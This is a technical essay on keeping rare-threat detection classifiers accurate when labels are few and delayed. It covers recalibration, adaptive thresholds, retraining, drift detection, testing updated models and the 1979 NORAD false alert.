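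The task is much harder without labels. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that corrects the scores for a guessed base rate, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. They trained a neural network on two equally common classes and tested it on data where one class made up 10%. The method estimated 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true figure. That is a good result for a base rate of 10%, but an error of several percentage points would be many times larger than a base rate of 0.1%. The method also needs well-calibrated scores, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident.

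The invented system shows how little can be learned from alarms without labels. If attacks rose from 10 to 50 a year, alarms would rise from 200 to about 231. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 1.9% to 2.2%, perhaps from a more sensitive sensor, would have the same effect. Someone has to investigate the alarms to tell which has happened.

### When threats no longer look the same

The correction works only if threats still look the same. Recent papers, such as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), state this assumption explicitly. Suppose the 40 extra attacks use a new method that the classifier scores no higher than harmless events. About one of them sets off an alarm by chance, so precision stays near 4%, but the correction would put a typical alarm's chance of being right at 17%. The detection rate falls from 80% to about 18%. The corrected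 scores would add up to roughly the right number of attacks but assign them to the wrong events.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy. It divides each class into subclasses, which might be types of missile or methods of intrusion, and lets their proportions change. This would help if attackers switched between known methods, but not if they invented a new one.

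Singh found a more extreme failure in the second half of 2010. For the ten-day forecasts, the chance that a stock about to enter a flagged episode scored above one that was not had fallen to 14%, compared with 50% for random scores. With the ranking nearly reversed, no threshold could make the model useful, and recalibration would require a negative *b*, which few maintainers would trust. Monitoring the inputs would not have revealed the failure, because they had shifted less than half as much as in another period when the ranking did not reverse. The relationship between the outcome and several measures of volatility and asymmetry had changed, and detecting that requires labels.

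### Pulling the update towards the old values

With few labels, a recalibration can easily make the scores worse. A penalty reduces this risk by making large changes harder to justify. The maintainers choose *a* and *b* to minimise

(misfit to the new labels) + *a*² / (2*s*²) + (*b* − 1)² / (2*u*²),

where the misfit is the negative log-likelihood, a standard measure that is large when outcomes were improbable under the scores. The constants *s* and *u* set how far *a* and *b* can easily move from their old values of 0 and 1. The Bayesian version treats the penalty as a prior, as in the Beta-binomial update, and averages over plausible values of *a* and *b* instead of choosing the best one.

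In the example above, 8 of the 200 alarms were threats, which suggested halving the odds. The unpenalised estimate of *a* is therefore −0.69, with a standard error of about 0.35. If *s* is 0.5, the penalised estimate is −0.46, and the maintainers multiply the odds by 0.63. If *s* is 0.1, they multiply the odds by 0.95.

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) tested the Bayesian version on clinical models, updating it as each outcome arrived. They also tested a variant that allows the right correction to change over time. Their main measure was a calibration index for which zero is ideal. In simulations of 500 patients with shifts in the data, the original model scored 0.91, ordinary refitting without a prior 0.40, the Bayesian method 0.35, and the variant 0.30.

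They then used 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020 to predict diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The index fell from 1.53 for the original model to 0.69 with the Bayesian method and 0.45 with the variant. The ability to rank patients barely changed, as expected from recalibration. This is good evidence that the method works for an outcome with a base rate of 2.6%. But the data contained 2,756 diagnoses, and the invented system would need 276 years to accumulate that many positive cases.

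The method also comes with guarantees that hold for any sequence of data. Feng and colleagues measure how much worse the updated model does than the original, on average, and call this Type I regret. Type II regret compares the updated model with the best series of corrections in hindsight. Updating more eagerly tends to raise the first and lower the second. For the basic method with *d* adjustable numbers and *T* outcomes, Type I regret is at most on the order of

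(*d*/*T*) × ln(1 + *T*/*d*).

For the invented system, with *d* = 2 and *T* = 10,000, this comes to about 0.0017 per event, ignoring constants. Because threats are so rare, a model that gives every event the base rate has an average loss of only 0.0079. The update could therefore increase the loss by about a fifth in the first year without violating the guarantee. After ten years the figure would be about 3%. A tighter prior would strengthen the guarantee immediately but would slow correction.

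These guarantees cover only average performance. Feng and colleagues note that the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, or for a particular group of patients. In a warning system, the scores could improve overall while getting worse for the kind of attack that matters most. The method also assumes accurate outcomes for every case, which one-sided feedback doesn't provide.

*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) describes a related method for data that keep drifting. The method updates *a* and *b* continually, then adds another correction based on past errors, in case no values of *a* and *b* fit well.

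### Controlling the error rate automatically

A system can adjust its own error rate instead of the scores. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range or set of answers that should contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes a method that widens these sets after each error and narrows them slightly after each success, so that the long-run error rate approaches the target no matter how the data change.

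The same idea can control false alarms. After each event,

new threshold = old threshold + *η* × (*e* − *α*),

where *e* is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, *α* is the target rate, and *η* is the step size. With a 2% target, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.98*η*, and every other event lowers it by 0.02*η*. Because of these small downward steps, the threshold settles near the target instead of climbing as it does when maintainers react only to errors.

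Test results are encouraging where labels are plentiful. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the running costs of AI systems, calibrated its limits on short conversations and applied them to long ones. Fixed limits covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, while adaptive limits covered 90.0%. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes an adaptive method that also revises its past predictions as new data arrive. In one simulation with a 90% target, its intervals covered 90.5% of outcomes, while the standard adaptive method covered between 91% and 96% with intervals at least a third wider.

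A large step size makes the threshold react to noise. In simulations in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026), raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 when nothing had changed made a combined measure of interval width and error about 7% worse, with no gain in coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a version of the method that adapts to the size of the changes, so the maintainers don't need to know that size in advance.

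A long-run average is a weak promise, however. A system that raised an alarm on everything for one week in fifty, and on nothing the rest of the time, would meet a 2% target. Controlling misses this way is also impractical with so few attacks. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a limit on the gap between the actual and target error rates after *T* labeled events:

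gap ≤ *B*/(*ηT*) + (*D* + 1)/*T*,

where *B* is the range of the scores and *D* is the longest label delay, counted in events. For scores from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.05, guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of its target would take about 420 attacks, or 42 years, even without any delay.

### Automatic control with late labels

False alarms are common enough to control, but delay weakens the guarantee. Without delay, the formula limits the gap between the actual and target false-alarm rates to about 0.2 percentage points after a year of 10,000 events. If every label takes eleven weeks, or about 2,100 events, the limit rises to 21 points, which is too loose to be useful for a 2% target. After ten years it is still about 2 points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also finds that constants in its guarantees grow in proportion to the delay. These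 are worst-case limits, and ordinary performance should be much better.

A more practical danger is overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that the system can issue several predictions before the effect of an update appears. Suppose the invented system's false alarms jump from 16 a month to 24, and each month the maintainers make the correction needed to bring the rate in the latest labels back to 16. With an eleven-week delay, they cut false alarms by a third three times before the first cut shows up in the labels. The rate falls to about 7 a month, and more attacks go undetected. The maintainers can avoid this by waiting for labels from after one change before making the next.

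They could also adjust the threshold to control the total number of alarms, which they know immediately, since 96% of alarms are false. But a wave of real attacks would then raise the threshold when it should fall. An adversary could raise it deliberately by staging harmless events, so a person should approve any large change to the threshold.

The value of following late labels depends on how long they stay relevant. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors still help to predict new ones. In simulations where each error partly carried over into the next, large steps worked best when this ratio was well below 1, and very small steps worked best once it passed about 1. The best step size depended less on the ratio in other kinds of data. In the invented system, the delay is eleven weeks. If attackers keep their habits for a year, that delay is short, and the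 ratio is about 0.2. If their habits last a month, the ratio is about 2.5, and the maintainers would probably do better to change the threshold very little.

Staff may also be unable to follow every open case until its label arrives. Wang and Simeone handle this by tracking a random selection of cases and weighting their labels, as in a targeted audit. They proved that the error shrinks at the same rate as with full tracking even if the number of cases tracked at once grows only with the logarithm of *T*/*D*. For ten years of the invented system's events, that logarithm is about 4, while about 2,100 cases await labels at any time. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so staff would have to track more than 4 cases, but probably still few enough for a team of investigators.

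## Retraining on few labels as the threat changes

A new threshold or recalibration won't help when attackers adopt a method that the classifier scores like an ordinary event. Suppose the groups near the border post stop gathering in vehicles at night and start arriving on foot by day. If these arrivals score 0.1%, the same as thousands of harmless events, no threshold will separate them. Retraining can separate them because it changes how much each feature counts, and therefore how events rank. But the maintainers then have to estimate far more numbers from the same ten attacks a year.

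### Overfitting and forgetting

A flexible model trained on only a few attacks will overfit, meaning that it will learn coincidental features of those attacks along with the real warning signs. Suppose the data include 1,000 yes/no features that have nothing to do with attacks, each true of 10% of events. By chance, about 13 of them will be true of at least four of the year's ten attacks, which makes them appear at least four times as common among attacks as among harmless events. A model that treats three of these features as real, independent evidence will multiply the odds of a threat by at least 64 for any event that has all three. It will do very well on the ten attacks it was trained on and badly on the next ten.

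Forgetting is the opposite problem. If the new labels contain no example of an old method, retraining can change the weights that used to detect it. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested for this in malware detectors that were updated every month, by running the final month's model on files from the first year after training. Every update had included the original labeled data but not data from the months in between. On one collection of Android apps, the final model did worse than the models in use that year and missed more malware. On another collection, the final neural network did better than its predecessors, so forgetting does not always happen.

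Old patterns sometimes return. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that recognised 21 types of household device from their network traffic and was left unchanged for two years. It got worse at recognising 11 of them, while its performance on four others dropped and then recovered. One smart-home hub became hard to recognise in February 2023 and was recognisable again by August. If the classifier had been retrained only on the hub's traffic from that spring, it might have failed to recognise the hub in the autumn. An adversary who goes back to an old method would benefit from the same kind of forgetting.

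### Defences against both

The penalty that holds a recalibration near its old values also works for retraining. The maintainers choose the weights *w* to minimise

(misfit to the new labels) + Σ (*w*ⱼ − old *w*ⱼ)² / (2*s*²),

where *w*ⱼ is the weight on feature *j*, and a smaller *s* holds the weights closer to the old model. Take a sign that the old model ignored and that 1% of harmless events show. Without a penalty, the sign multiplies the odds of a threat by about 11 if one of the year's ten attacks showed it, by 25 if two did, and by 99 if five did. With *s* = 1 the figures are about 2, 5 and 23. One coincidence then does little harm, while a sign that half the attacks share still counts heavily. The drawback is that the model also discounts a real new method until several attacks have used it.

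Replay, or training again on stored examples, protects against forgetting. After five years the invented system has only 50 attacks, so the maintainers can keep all of them but must decide how to weight them. If four of this year's ten attacks used a new method, they make up 8% of the stored attacks. Counting each of this year's attacks three times raises that share to 17%, but it also gives ten cases more influence than such a small sample justifies.

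Alam and colleagues tested the value of the original examples by leaving them out of the updates. In the early period, this lowered F1 only slightly, by about 2 points on one Android collection and 4 on the other. Over a longer period on the second collection, F1 without the original examples averaged 0.61, while a model that was never updated averaged 0.67 over the full five-and-a-half-year test. These updates used the model's own guesses instead of real labels, which probably made the original examples more valuable.

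With a neural network, maintainers can also freeze most of the model and retrain only the last layers. A small network with 100 features and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units has 8,577 parameters, of which 33 are in the final layer. Ten attacks provide little data for fitting 33 parameters and far too little for fitting all 8,577. But the frozen layers still compute the same combinations of features, so if they discard the difference between a harmless group on foot and an attacking one, retraining the final layer can't recover it.

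### Oversampling and simulated attacks

Another approach is oversampling, which adds threats to the training data by repeating real ones or blending them. The best-known blending method, SMOTE, picks two similar threats and creates a new one between them. It might combine a gathering of 6 vehicles at 1 a.m. with one of 14 at 3 a.m. to produce a gathering of 10 at 2 a.m. This fills gaps between known attacks but doesn't cover methods that nobody has seen. If the two attacks used different methods, the blend may describe something no attacker would do.

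Late labels make this worse, because the threats available for blending are old ones. Awad and Sengar point out in *When Does Oversampling Help?* (November 2026) that the artificial examples can then reinforce an outdated picture of the threat. They tested nine resampling methods and six plain models on six artificial data streams and six real ones, delaying the labels on the real streams by up to 1% of the stream's length. They compared resampling with a method that takes less computation, in which the system rescores an event awaiting its label after labels for earlier events have updated the model.

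On the artificial streams, scoring again helped every resampling method, and the best of them reached 0.80 on a measure combining the success rates on both classes, compared with 0.66 for the best plain model. Little of this carried over to real data. Awad and Sengar tested whether scoring again helped each resampled model more than its plain counterpart, and found a detectable difference for only one pair in nine. That pair used naive Bayes, a simple model with no mechanism for adapting to drift, and other models still outperformed it. The best resampling method beat the best plain model on four of the six real streams, but only by 0.004 to about 0.03.

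The stream closest to the invented system contained card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. On this stream, the best resampling method scored 0.902 and plain naive Bayes scored 0.897. Another resampling method scored 0.868 after replaying 2.9 million examples, ten times as many as the stream contained. Even this stream had nearly 500 frauds, and the invented system would need almost 50 years to collect that many positive examples.

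Rescoring events is less useful for early warning than these results suggest. The improved score arrives shortly before the label, and with an eleven-week delay the attack has usually happened by then. Rescoring could still expose an intruder who has been inside a network for two months.

Of these additions, only simulated attacks can include a method not yet seen in practice, provided their designers thought of it. With 1,000 simulated attacks and 10 real ones, the model mostly learns to recognise the simulator's output, including its errors. If each real attack has a weight of 1, giving the simulated attacks a combined weight of 10 would keep the real ones at half of the total. The maintainers should also measure detection on real attacks alone, since a high score on simulated ones may show only that the model recognises the simulator's output.

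### Telling drift from luck

The invented system raises 192 false alarms a year, an average of 3.7 a week. In about two weeks of every year, the count will reach eight or more by chance. Maintainers who retrained after each such week would be fitting the model to noise.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a lasting change in such counts. At the end of each month the maintainers calculate

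new sum = max(0, old sum + false alarms this month − 20).

The expected monthly count is 16, and the maintainers want to catch a rise to 24. They subtract 20, halfway between the two, from each month's count and add the result to a running sum that cannot go below zero. In normal times the sum keeps falling back to zero, and they investigate once it reaches 8. Monthly counts of 15, 22, 24, 19 and 23 give sums of 0, 2, 6, 5 and 8, so the detector signals in the fifth month. None of those months is alarming by itself, since chance alone produces a month with 24 or more about every two years. The detector gives a false alarm about once in eleven years and catches a rise to 24 after a little under three months on average.

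That assumes the maintainers know at once which alarms were false. If every label takes eleven weeks, the signal comes more than five months after the rise began. False alarms are also far more common than attacks. Attacks are so rare that a fall in the detection rate would take years to show, whichever detector is used.

Detectors that watch only the inputs avoid the wait but react to harmless changes. Azizi and colleagues built one for their device classifier. It learns the usual values of 22 traffic features, such as packet counts and timing, for each device type. It flags a connection if any feature's value is among the rarest 1% for the type the classifier assigned. If the features varied independently, the detector would flag about a fifth of connections even when nothing had changed. When the researchers left it unchanged for two years, it flagged 77% of the connections that the classifier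 got wrong and 51% of those it got right. At the 51% rate, the invented system would flag about 5,000 harmless events a year. The detector also lists the unusual features, which could help an analyst find out what has changed.

Input detectors can also miss changes that matter. The ranking of the stock-price models described earlier reversed without an especially large shift in the inputs. Even a detector that uses labels may be a poor guide to how much damage a change does. Awad and Sengar ran a common one on the errors of a simple model. It found 74 changes in a stream of insect-sensor readings, where late labels hardly hurt performance, but only 45 in a stream of forest data, where several methods lost more than half of their score at the longest delay.

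Retraining also complicates monitoring, because it can remove the errors that a monitor is designed to detect. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, applied a more elaborate CUSUM to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The CUSUM tracks whether patients with a given score still have nausea as often as before. It raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model fixed, but the model adapted and stayed calibrated when they retrained it continually. If a monitor on a retrained warning system raises no alarm, the scores still match the outcomes, but the threat may have changed a great deal. Running a fixed model alongside would show whether it has.

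Feng and colleagues also require separate data for updating and for monitoring, since a monitor that reuses the training outcomes can give invalid results. Hospitals have enough data for this, but the invented system would have only five attacks a year for each purpose. Because treatment changes outcomes, they monitor only untreated patients. They proved that this is valid if either the decision to treat depends only on the score and other recorded facts, or any bias in who goes untreated stays constant. Both conditions could fail if commanders gradually lose faith in the alarms and begin to decide on other grounds which ones to answer.

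### Which events to label

When analysts can check only a few events, choosing them at random can work better than choosing the ones a drift detector flags. Azizi and colleagues reported this in August 2026, after retraining a device classifier every week for two years. The classifier reached an average F1 of 0.917 when they labeled only the flagged connections, and 0.965 when they labeled the same number chosen at random. The flagged connections came from only part of the new behaviour, so neither the classifier nor the detector, which was trained on the same labels, learned the rest.

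The comparison favors random choice because the number of flags shrank in the first arrangement, leaving the flagged selection with labels for only 2.66% of the traffic, against 10.15% for random choice. A fairer test gave both methods the same labeling budget of 0.1%, about 33 connections a week. Random choice then had a small but real advantage, scoring 0.897 against 0.885 for choosing the connections about which the classifier was least confident. The detector was more useful for deciding how many connections to label each week. Adjusting the number to the share it flagged gave a score of 0.893 with about 17% fewer labels.

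Alam and colleagues got the opposite result with malware. With 50 labels a month, choosing the files the model was least certain about gave an F1 of 0.81 on one Android collection, against 0.63 for random files, and 0.89 against 0.79 on the other. Rarity may partly explain this. Malware made up about 4% of the first collection, so a random 50 files contained about two malicious ones, and the score depended on how well the model recognised that one class. Some types in the device study were probably just as rare, but its score was averaged over all 21. The invented system's threats are far rarer still. As with its audits, analysts who want examples of attacks have to look where attacks are more likely, but random checks are still a good way to track changes in harmless behaviour.

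### Learning from the model's own guesses

A model can also label new events itself and train on its most confident guesses, a method called pseudo-labeling. This costs almost nothing and requires no waiting for labels, which appeals to developers of malware detectors, who face new files daily and have few analysts. But training on a wrong guess makes the model more confident in the same mistake.

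ADAPT, the method of Alam and colleagues, tries to limit this by treating the two classes differently. Malware changes faster than ordinary software because its authors are trying to evade detection, so a detector tends to be less sure about new malware. ADAPT therefore accepts a "malicious" guess at a confidence of roughly 65% to 70% but demands 96% to 98% for "harmless". Each month it moves these limits towards the model's average confidence in that class:

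new limit = *λ* × (average confidence) + (1 − *λ*) × (base limit),

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. It then adds altered and blended copies of the examples, partly to make the model less overconfident, and retrains on these together with the original data.

Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with three types of model on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF files. It improved F1 in 12 of the 15 combinations and lowered it by 0.002 or less in the rest. The gains were largest where drift was worst. With XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, self-labeling raised F1 on the hardest collection, which held Android files, from 0.45 to 0.57. Retraining on true labels raised it to 0.68, so self-labeling achieved about half of that gain. On the other Android collection, the share of malware missed fell from 43% to 22%, but the false-alarm rate more than doubled, from 1.0% to 2.3%.

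In the same tests, two older self-labeling methods did worse than models that were never updated. On a collection of Windows files, adaptive random forest scored 0.70 and DroidEvolver++ scored 0.77, while models without updates scored between 0.86 and 0.92. The adaptive forest had come to flag 92% of harmless files. On the PDF collection, it instead missed 80% of malicious files, and its F1 was 0.30, compared with at least 0.97 for models without updates. Alam and colleagues attribute the failures to self-reinforcing errors and to settings that did not suit the Windows data, because they had deliberately not tuned them separately for it. An organisation that lets a model label its own data could not be sure in advance whether the model would flag harmless cases or miss real threats, and could not notice the failure quickly without independent labels.

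The method is far more dangerous for early warning because real threats are rare. If the invented system labelled all 200 of its alarms as threats, it would train on 192 false examples and 8 real ones. If it labelled the other 9,800 events as harmless, 99.98% of those labels would be right, but the two wrong ones would be the missed attacks, which it most needs to learn from. A 98% confidence threshold would not help much if the model scored a new method of attack near zero, because the "harmless" label would then pass with more than 99% confidence.

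### Whether to retrain, wait or go back

When a detector signals a change, the maintainers can retrain the model, keep it and alert someone, or return to an earlier version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, November 2026) presents a policy that chooses among these options and compares it with six simpler ones. The policy retrains only if a detector has signalled a change, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has dropped by a set amount. If the evidence is weaker, it alerts an operator. A new model handles a fifth of the events at first and then all of them. The policy restores the old model if the new one does worse or the incoming data look corrupted.

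The researchers used eight real data streams and five that they had altered to include known changes or faults, and delayed each label by 800 events. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. No policy scored best on every stream. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, the top scorer on every stream was a policy that retrained on a fixed schedule or at every signal, apart from one tie. Removing the cautious policy's trial stage, and therefore its ability to go back, raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams. The policy had discarded many new models that would have helped because it tried them on short samples.

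On four streams, the cautious policy beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every signal and never retraining, but only when one retraining was counted as equivalent to a number of wrong predictions within a certain range. The range started at between 41 and 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream, and above its upper end it was better never to retrain. The cautious policy also retrained less often when nothing had changed. In 30 runs on a stream with one inserted change, it retrained 60 times before the change, compared with 510 times for the policy that retrained at every signal. On a stream of poker hands, which had no drift, scheduled retraining produced 379 useless updates and the cautious policy produced none.

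Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that the effect of label delay depends on the stream. Removing the delay raised the cautious policy's score by an average of about 1,800 correct predictions on one group of four streams, but lowered it by about 21,200, or roughly five percentage points of accuracy, on two streams of insect-sensor data. The drop may have occurred because the policy could retrain sooner and did so on data from the middle of a change, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Other settings also had mixed effects, and 10 of the 21 that the researchers varied helped one group of streams and hurt the other.

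These scores count every error equally, so they are a poor measure of performance on rare attacks, where a miss can matter more than a hundred false alarms. Retraining a warning system is also likely to take a lot of work, because each new version needs testing and approval before anyone relies on it. That favours the cautious policy, but its trial stage would hardly work in the invented system, because the 900 labeled events used to compare the two models would contain about one attack. The trial could show which model raises fewer false alarms but not which detects more attacks. In the experiment, the whole cycle, from the start of a change to the new model's approval, took about 6,400 events. With an eleven-week label delay, it would take the invented system at least a year, by which time attackers may have changed methods again.

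Returning to an earlier model makes most sense when the update was bad or the sensors are faulty. If the threat has changed, the earlier model is out of date too. Sadeghian and colleagues check for faults by looking for frozen values, missing data and readings far from their usual range. These checks caught 99.9% of blatantly corrupted readings but only 0.5% of subtly corrupted ones. On the subtly corrupted stream, the policy did return to earlier models, but it made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than retraining at every signal, a difference in accuracy of nearly five percentage points. The fault in that stream was permanent, which may have helped the policies that adapted to it. If engineers had repaired the sensor, a model trained on its faulty readings would have been wrong from then on.

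After going back, the maintainers must also decide when to allow retraining again. A fixed waiting period can outlast the fault and block a necessary update. Sadeghian and colleagues built a stream in which a real change followed soon after a sensor fault. In all 30 runs, a fixed wait of 5,000 events was still blocking retraining when the change came, and accuracy averaged 62%. Lifting the block after 200 clean readings in a row raised the average to 67%. They designed the stream to produce this situation, so the five-point gain doesn't indicate the usual benefit. In the invented system, though, 5,000 events take six months, so a fixed wait would block retraining for that long even if engineers repaired the sensor in a day.

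## Testing and approving an updated model

Before a retrained model replaces the one in service, someone has to judge whether it is better, and a year brings too few attacks to tell. Suppose there are ten attacks a year, and the old model detects 80% of attacks and the new one 90%. Detecting nine out of ten is only 1.4 times as likely with the new model as with the old one, and detecting all ten is only 3.2 times as likely. If each model faced its own ten attacks, the old one would detect more of them about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 200 attacks for each model, or 20 years of them.

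### Running both models on the same events

Giving both models the same events makes much better use of the data. The old model stays in use while the new one scores the same live stream, but nobody relies on the new scores. When the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so analysts can compare them by examining only the events on which the models disagree. A year of the invented system might look like this.

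| | Events | Real threats | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 140 | 8 | 132 |
| Only the old model does | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the new model does | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Neither does | 9,760 | 1 | 9,759 |

Staff already investigate the old model's alarms, so the trial adds 40 checks to their work. The new model raises 171 false alarms and the old one raises 192. If those counts came from two separate years, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. But both models are tested on the same events, so the comparison can be limited to false alarms that only one of them raises. The old model raises 60 of these and the new model 39, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

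The evidence on detection is still very weak, because only one event suggests that the new model catches more attacks. If the new model caught everything the old one caught plus one more attack each year, it would take five years to reach five disagreements, all in the new model's favor. Two equally good models would produce that result by chance once in 32 trials. Five years is much shorter than 20 years per model but still too long for most purposes. Threats that both models miss also go unnoticed in the trial, and models trained on the same records tend to miss the same threats.

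Prevented attacks also bias the comparison against the old model, because patrols respond only to its alarms. Attacks that only the new model predicts go ahead and count in its favour. For a fair comparison, staff have to either respond to both models' alarms or judge both sets by evidence that an attack was being prepared. If analysts find a real threat among the new model's alarms, they have to act on it regardless of the trial.

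### Replaying past attacks in order

Maintainers can test an updated model more quickly on stored data. They train it on events up to some date, test it on the following months, then move the date forward and repeat. At each date, the model may use only the labels that had arrived by then. If the maintainers instead split the events at random, they may train the model on a group's June attack and then credit it with recognising the same group's attack in May.

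The hypothetical system has five years of records, and reserving the first two years for training leaves 30 attacks for testing. If the new model catches 24 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 63% to 90%. Testers can run the old model on the same 30 attacks, so the comparison again depends only on the attacks that one model catches and the other misses.

Replays take little effort, so maintainers may be tempted to keep running them until a candidate looks good. Suppose they try 20 candidates that all have a true detection rate of 80%. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best one would more likely than not catch at least 28 of the 30 attacks, or 93%. Real candidates make many of the same errors, so the best score would overstate the true rate by less, but it would still overstate it. The maintainers should hold back some attacks until they have chosen a single candidate.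 With only 30 attacks, this is a real drawback, because each one held back leaves fewer for choosing the candidate.

Gaps in the record also distort a replay. Intrusions that nobody discovered count as harmless, so when a new model correctly flags one, the replay scores it as a false alarm.

### Inserting artificial threats

The remaining option is to add artificial attacks in place of the missing real ones. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial if they stopped the bag, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. Because the location of every artificial threat is known, the software can measure misses directly.

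The insertions can also change how well people search. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped volunteers stay alert through periods when targets were rare. These were laboratory tasks, but they suggest that inserting threats improves screening as well as measuring it, so the measured detection rate may hold only while the insertions continue.

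Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied projection data from airports and concluded in 2005 that judging individual screeners requires pooling results over many images, drawn from a large library that represents the real threats. How hard an item is to see depends on the angle, the clutter and what lies on top of it, so a screener's score on a few inserted images mostly reflects which images came up.

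For the invented system, testing with 200 artificial threats a year would narrow the interval around an 80% detection rate to 74–85%. But as with simulated attacks in training, a high detection rate on artificial threats may not carry over to real ones.

Engineers can test the model by adding artificial threats to the sensor data, or test the staff by adding them to the list of alarms. With 200 insertions and an 80% detection rate, the staff would see 160 artificial threats a year and 8 real ones. Since 20 out of 21 alarms that looked like genuine attacks would be tests, it would be natural for staff to start treating any such alarm as a test.

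### The alert of November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and missiles. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, and about ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. Within minutes, staff checked the raw satellite and radar data and found no sign of missiles.

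The attack was a test scenario. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. NORAD reportedly never reproduced exactly how this happened. It then built a test facility away from the mountain that housed the operational computers, so that engineers would not have to test software on a live system.

One source of information was free of the test data, and it saved the situation. Inserted threats should therefore never go into every sensor feed at once. Each inserted threat also needs a marker that is hidden from the model but becomes visible again before anything leaves the building, and a commander should be able to stop all insertions in a crisis.

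Engineers can test a model more safely by sending a copy of the live data to a copy of the model on a separate network and inserting artificial threats there. This measures the model's misses just as well, and no operator sees an artificial missile. Only a test of the operators requires artificial threats on their screens, and exercises announced in advance can replace some of those tests.

### Comparing the two models fairly

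The way engineers build a new model can decide the result of its comparison with the current model before the comparison starts. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied this for network intrusion detectors that retrain when a drift detector signals a change in traffic. Such a change doesn't mean the retrained model is better, and in some of their experiments, always installing it did worse than never updating.

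They define the value of switching as the new model's advantage over the next *H* periods,

value = Σ *w*ₖ × [BA(new model, period *k*) − BA(old model, period *k*)],

where the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on attacks and on harmless traffic. Nobody can observe this value when the decision is due. A test on events that already have labels is a stand-in for it.

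In tests on three public collections of network traffic, the average harm from updating had two causes. The first was that the new model had to rescale each feature, such as the bytes per connection, using the old model's average and spread, which no longer fitted the traffic. When each new model did its own scaling, the average harm under full drift disappeared. The second was that the new models had 512 training examples of each class, about a quarter of what the old ones had. With 2,000 examples of each class, the remaining average deficit in tests without drift disappeared too.

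Under gradual drift, going from 512 to 2,000 examples improved the result of switching by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 percentage points of balanced accuracy on the three collections, mainly through fewer false alarms. Even a half-point gain, if it came entirely from fewer false alarms, would mean about 100 fewer of them a year in the invented system. The losses occurred with a support vector classifier, which compares events by distance and is presumably sensitive to bad scaling. Random forests, logistic regression and a neural network did not lose on average.

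Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also tested whether a new model should have to beat the old one on a small labeled sample before replacing it. This check helped when the new model had one of the handicaps. When the two models were evenly matched, it had no detectable benefit on average, and the strictest version made results somewhat worse in one setting. None of the nine update policies was best in every setting, and their ranking changed with the amount of data used to build the new model.

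Partway through the study, an audit found identical records in both the training and test data. The researchers repeated the central experiments with each distinct record used in only one role. The effect of more data remained, but some of their earlier conclusions about particular policies became narrower. They were right to check for duplicates, and anyone who replays stored alarms should do the same.

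In thirteen chronological replays of real traffic, always installing the new model never did worse overall than never updating. This is reassuring for intrusion detection, but if the replays were independent, the result would still be compatible with that policy doing worse in about a fifth of cases.

Early warning is much closer to the handicapped set-up. The invented system would need 51 years to collect 512 attacks, so a model trained only on recent events will always have too little data. According to these results, a check before installation is most useful when data is this scarce, but the labeled sample then contains almost no attacks. The lessons that are easier to follow apply better to early warning. The new model should do its own scaling and train on old attacks as well as recent ones, so that a poor result reflects the update and not a shortage of examples.

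### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of June 5, 2026, and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to follow.

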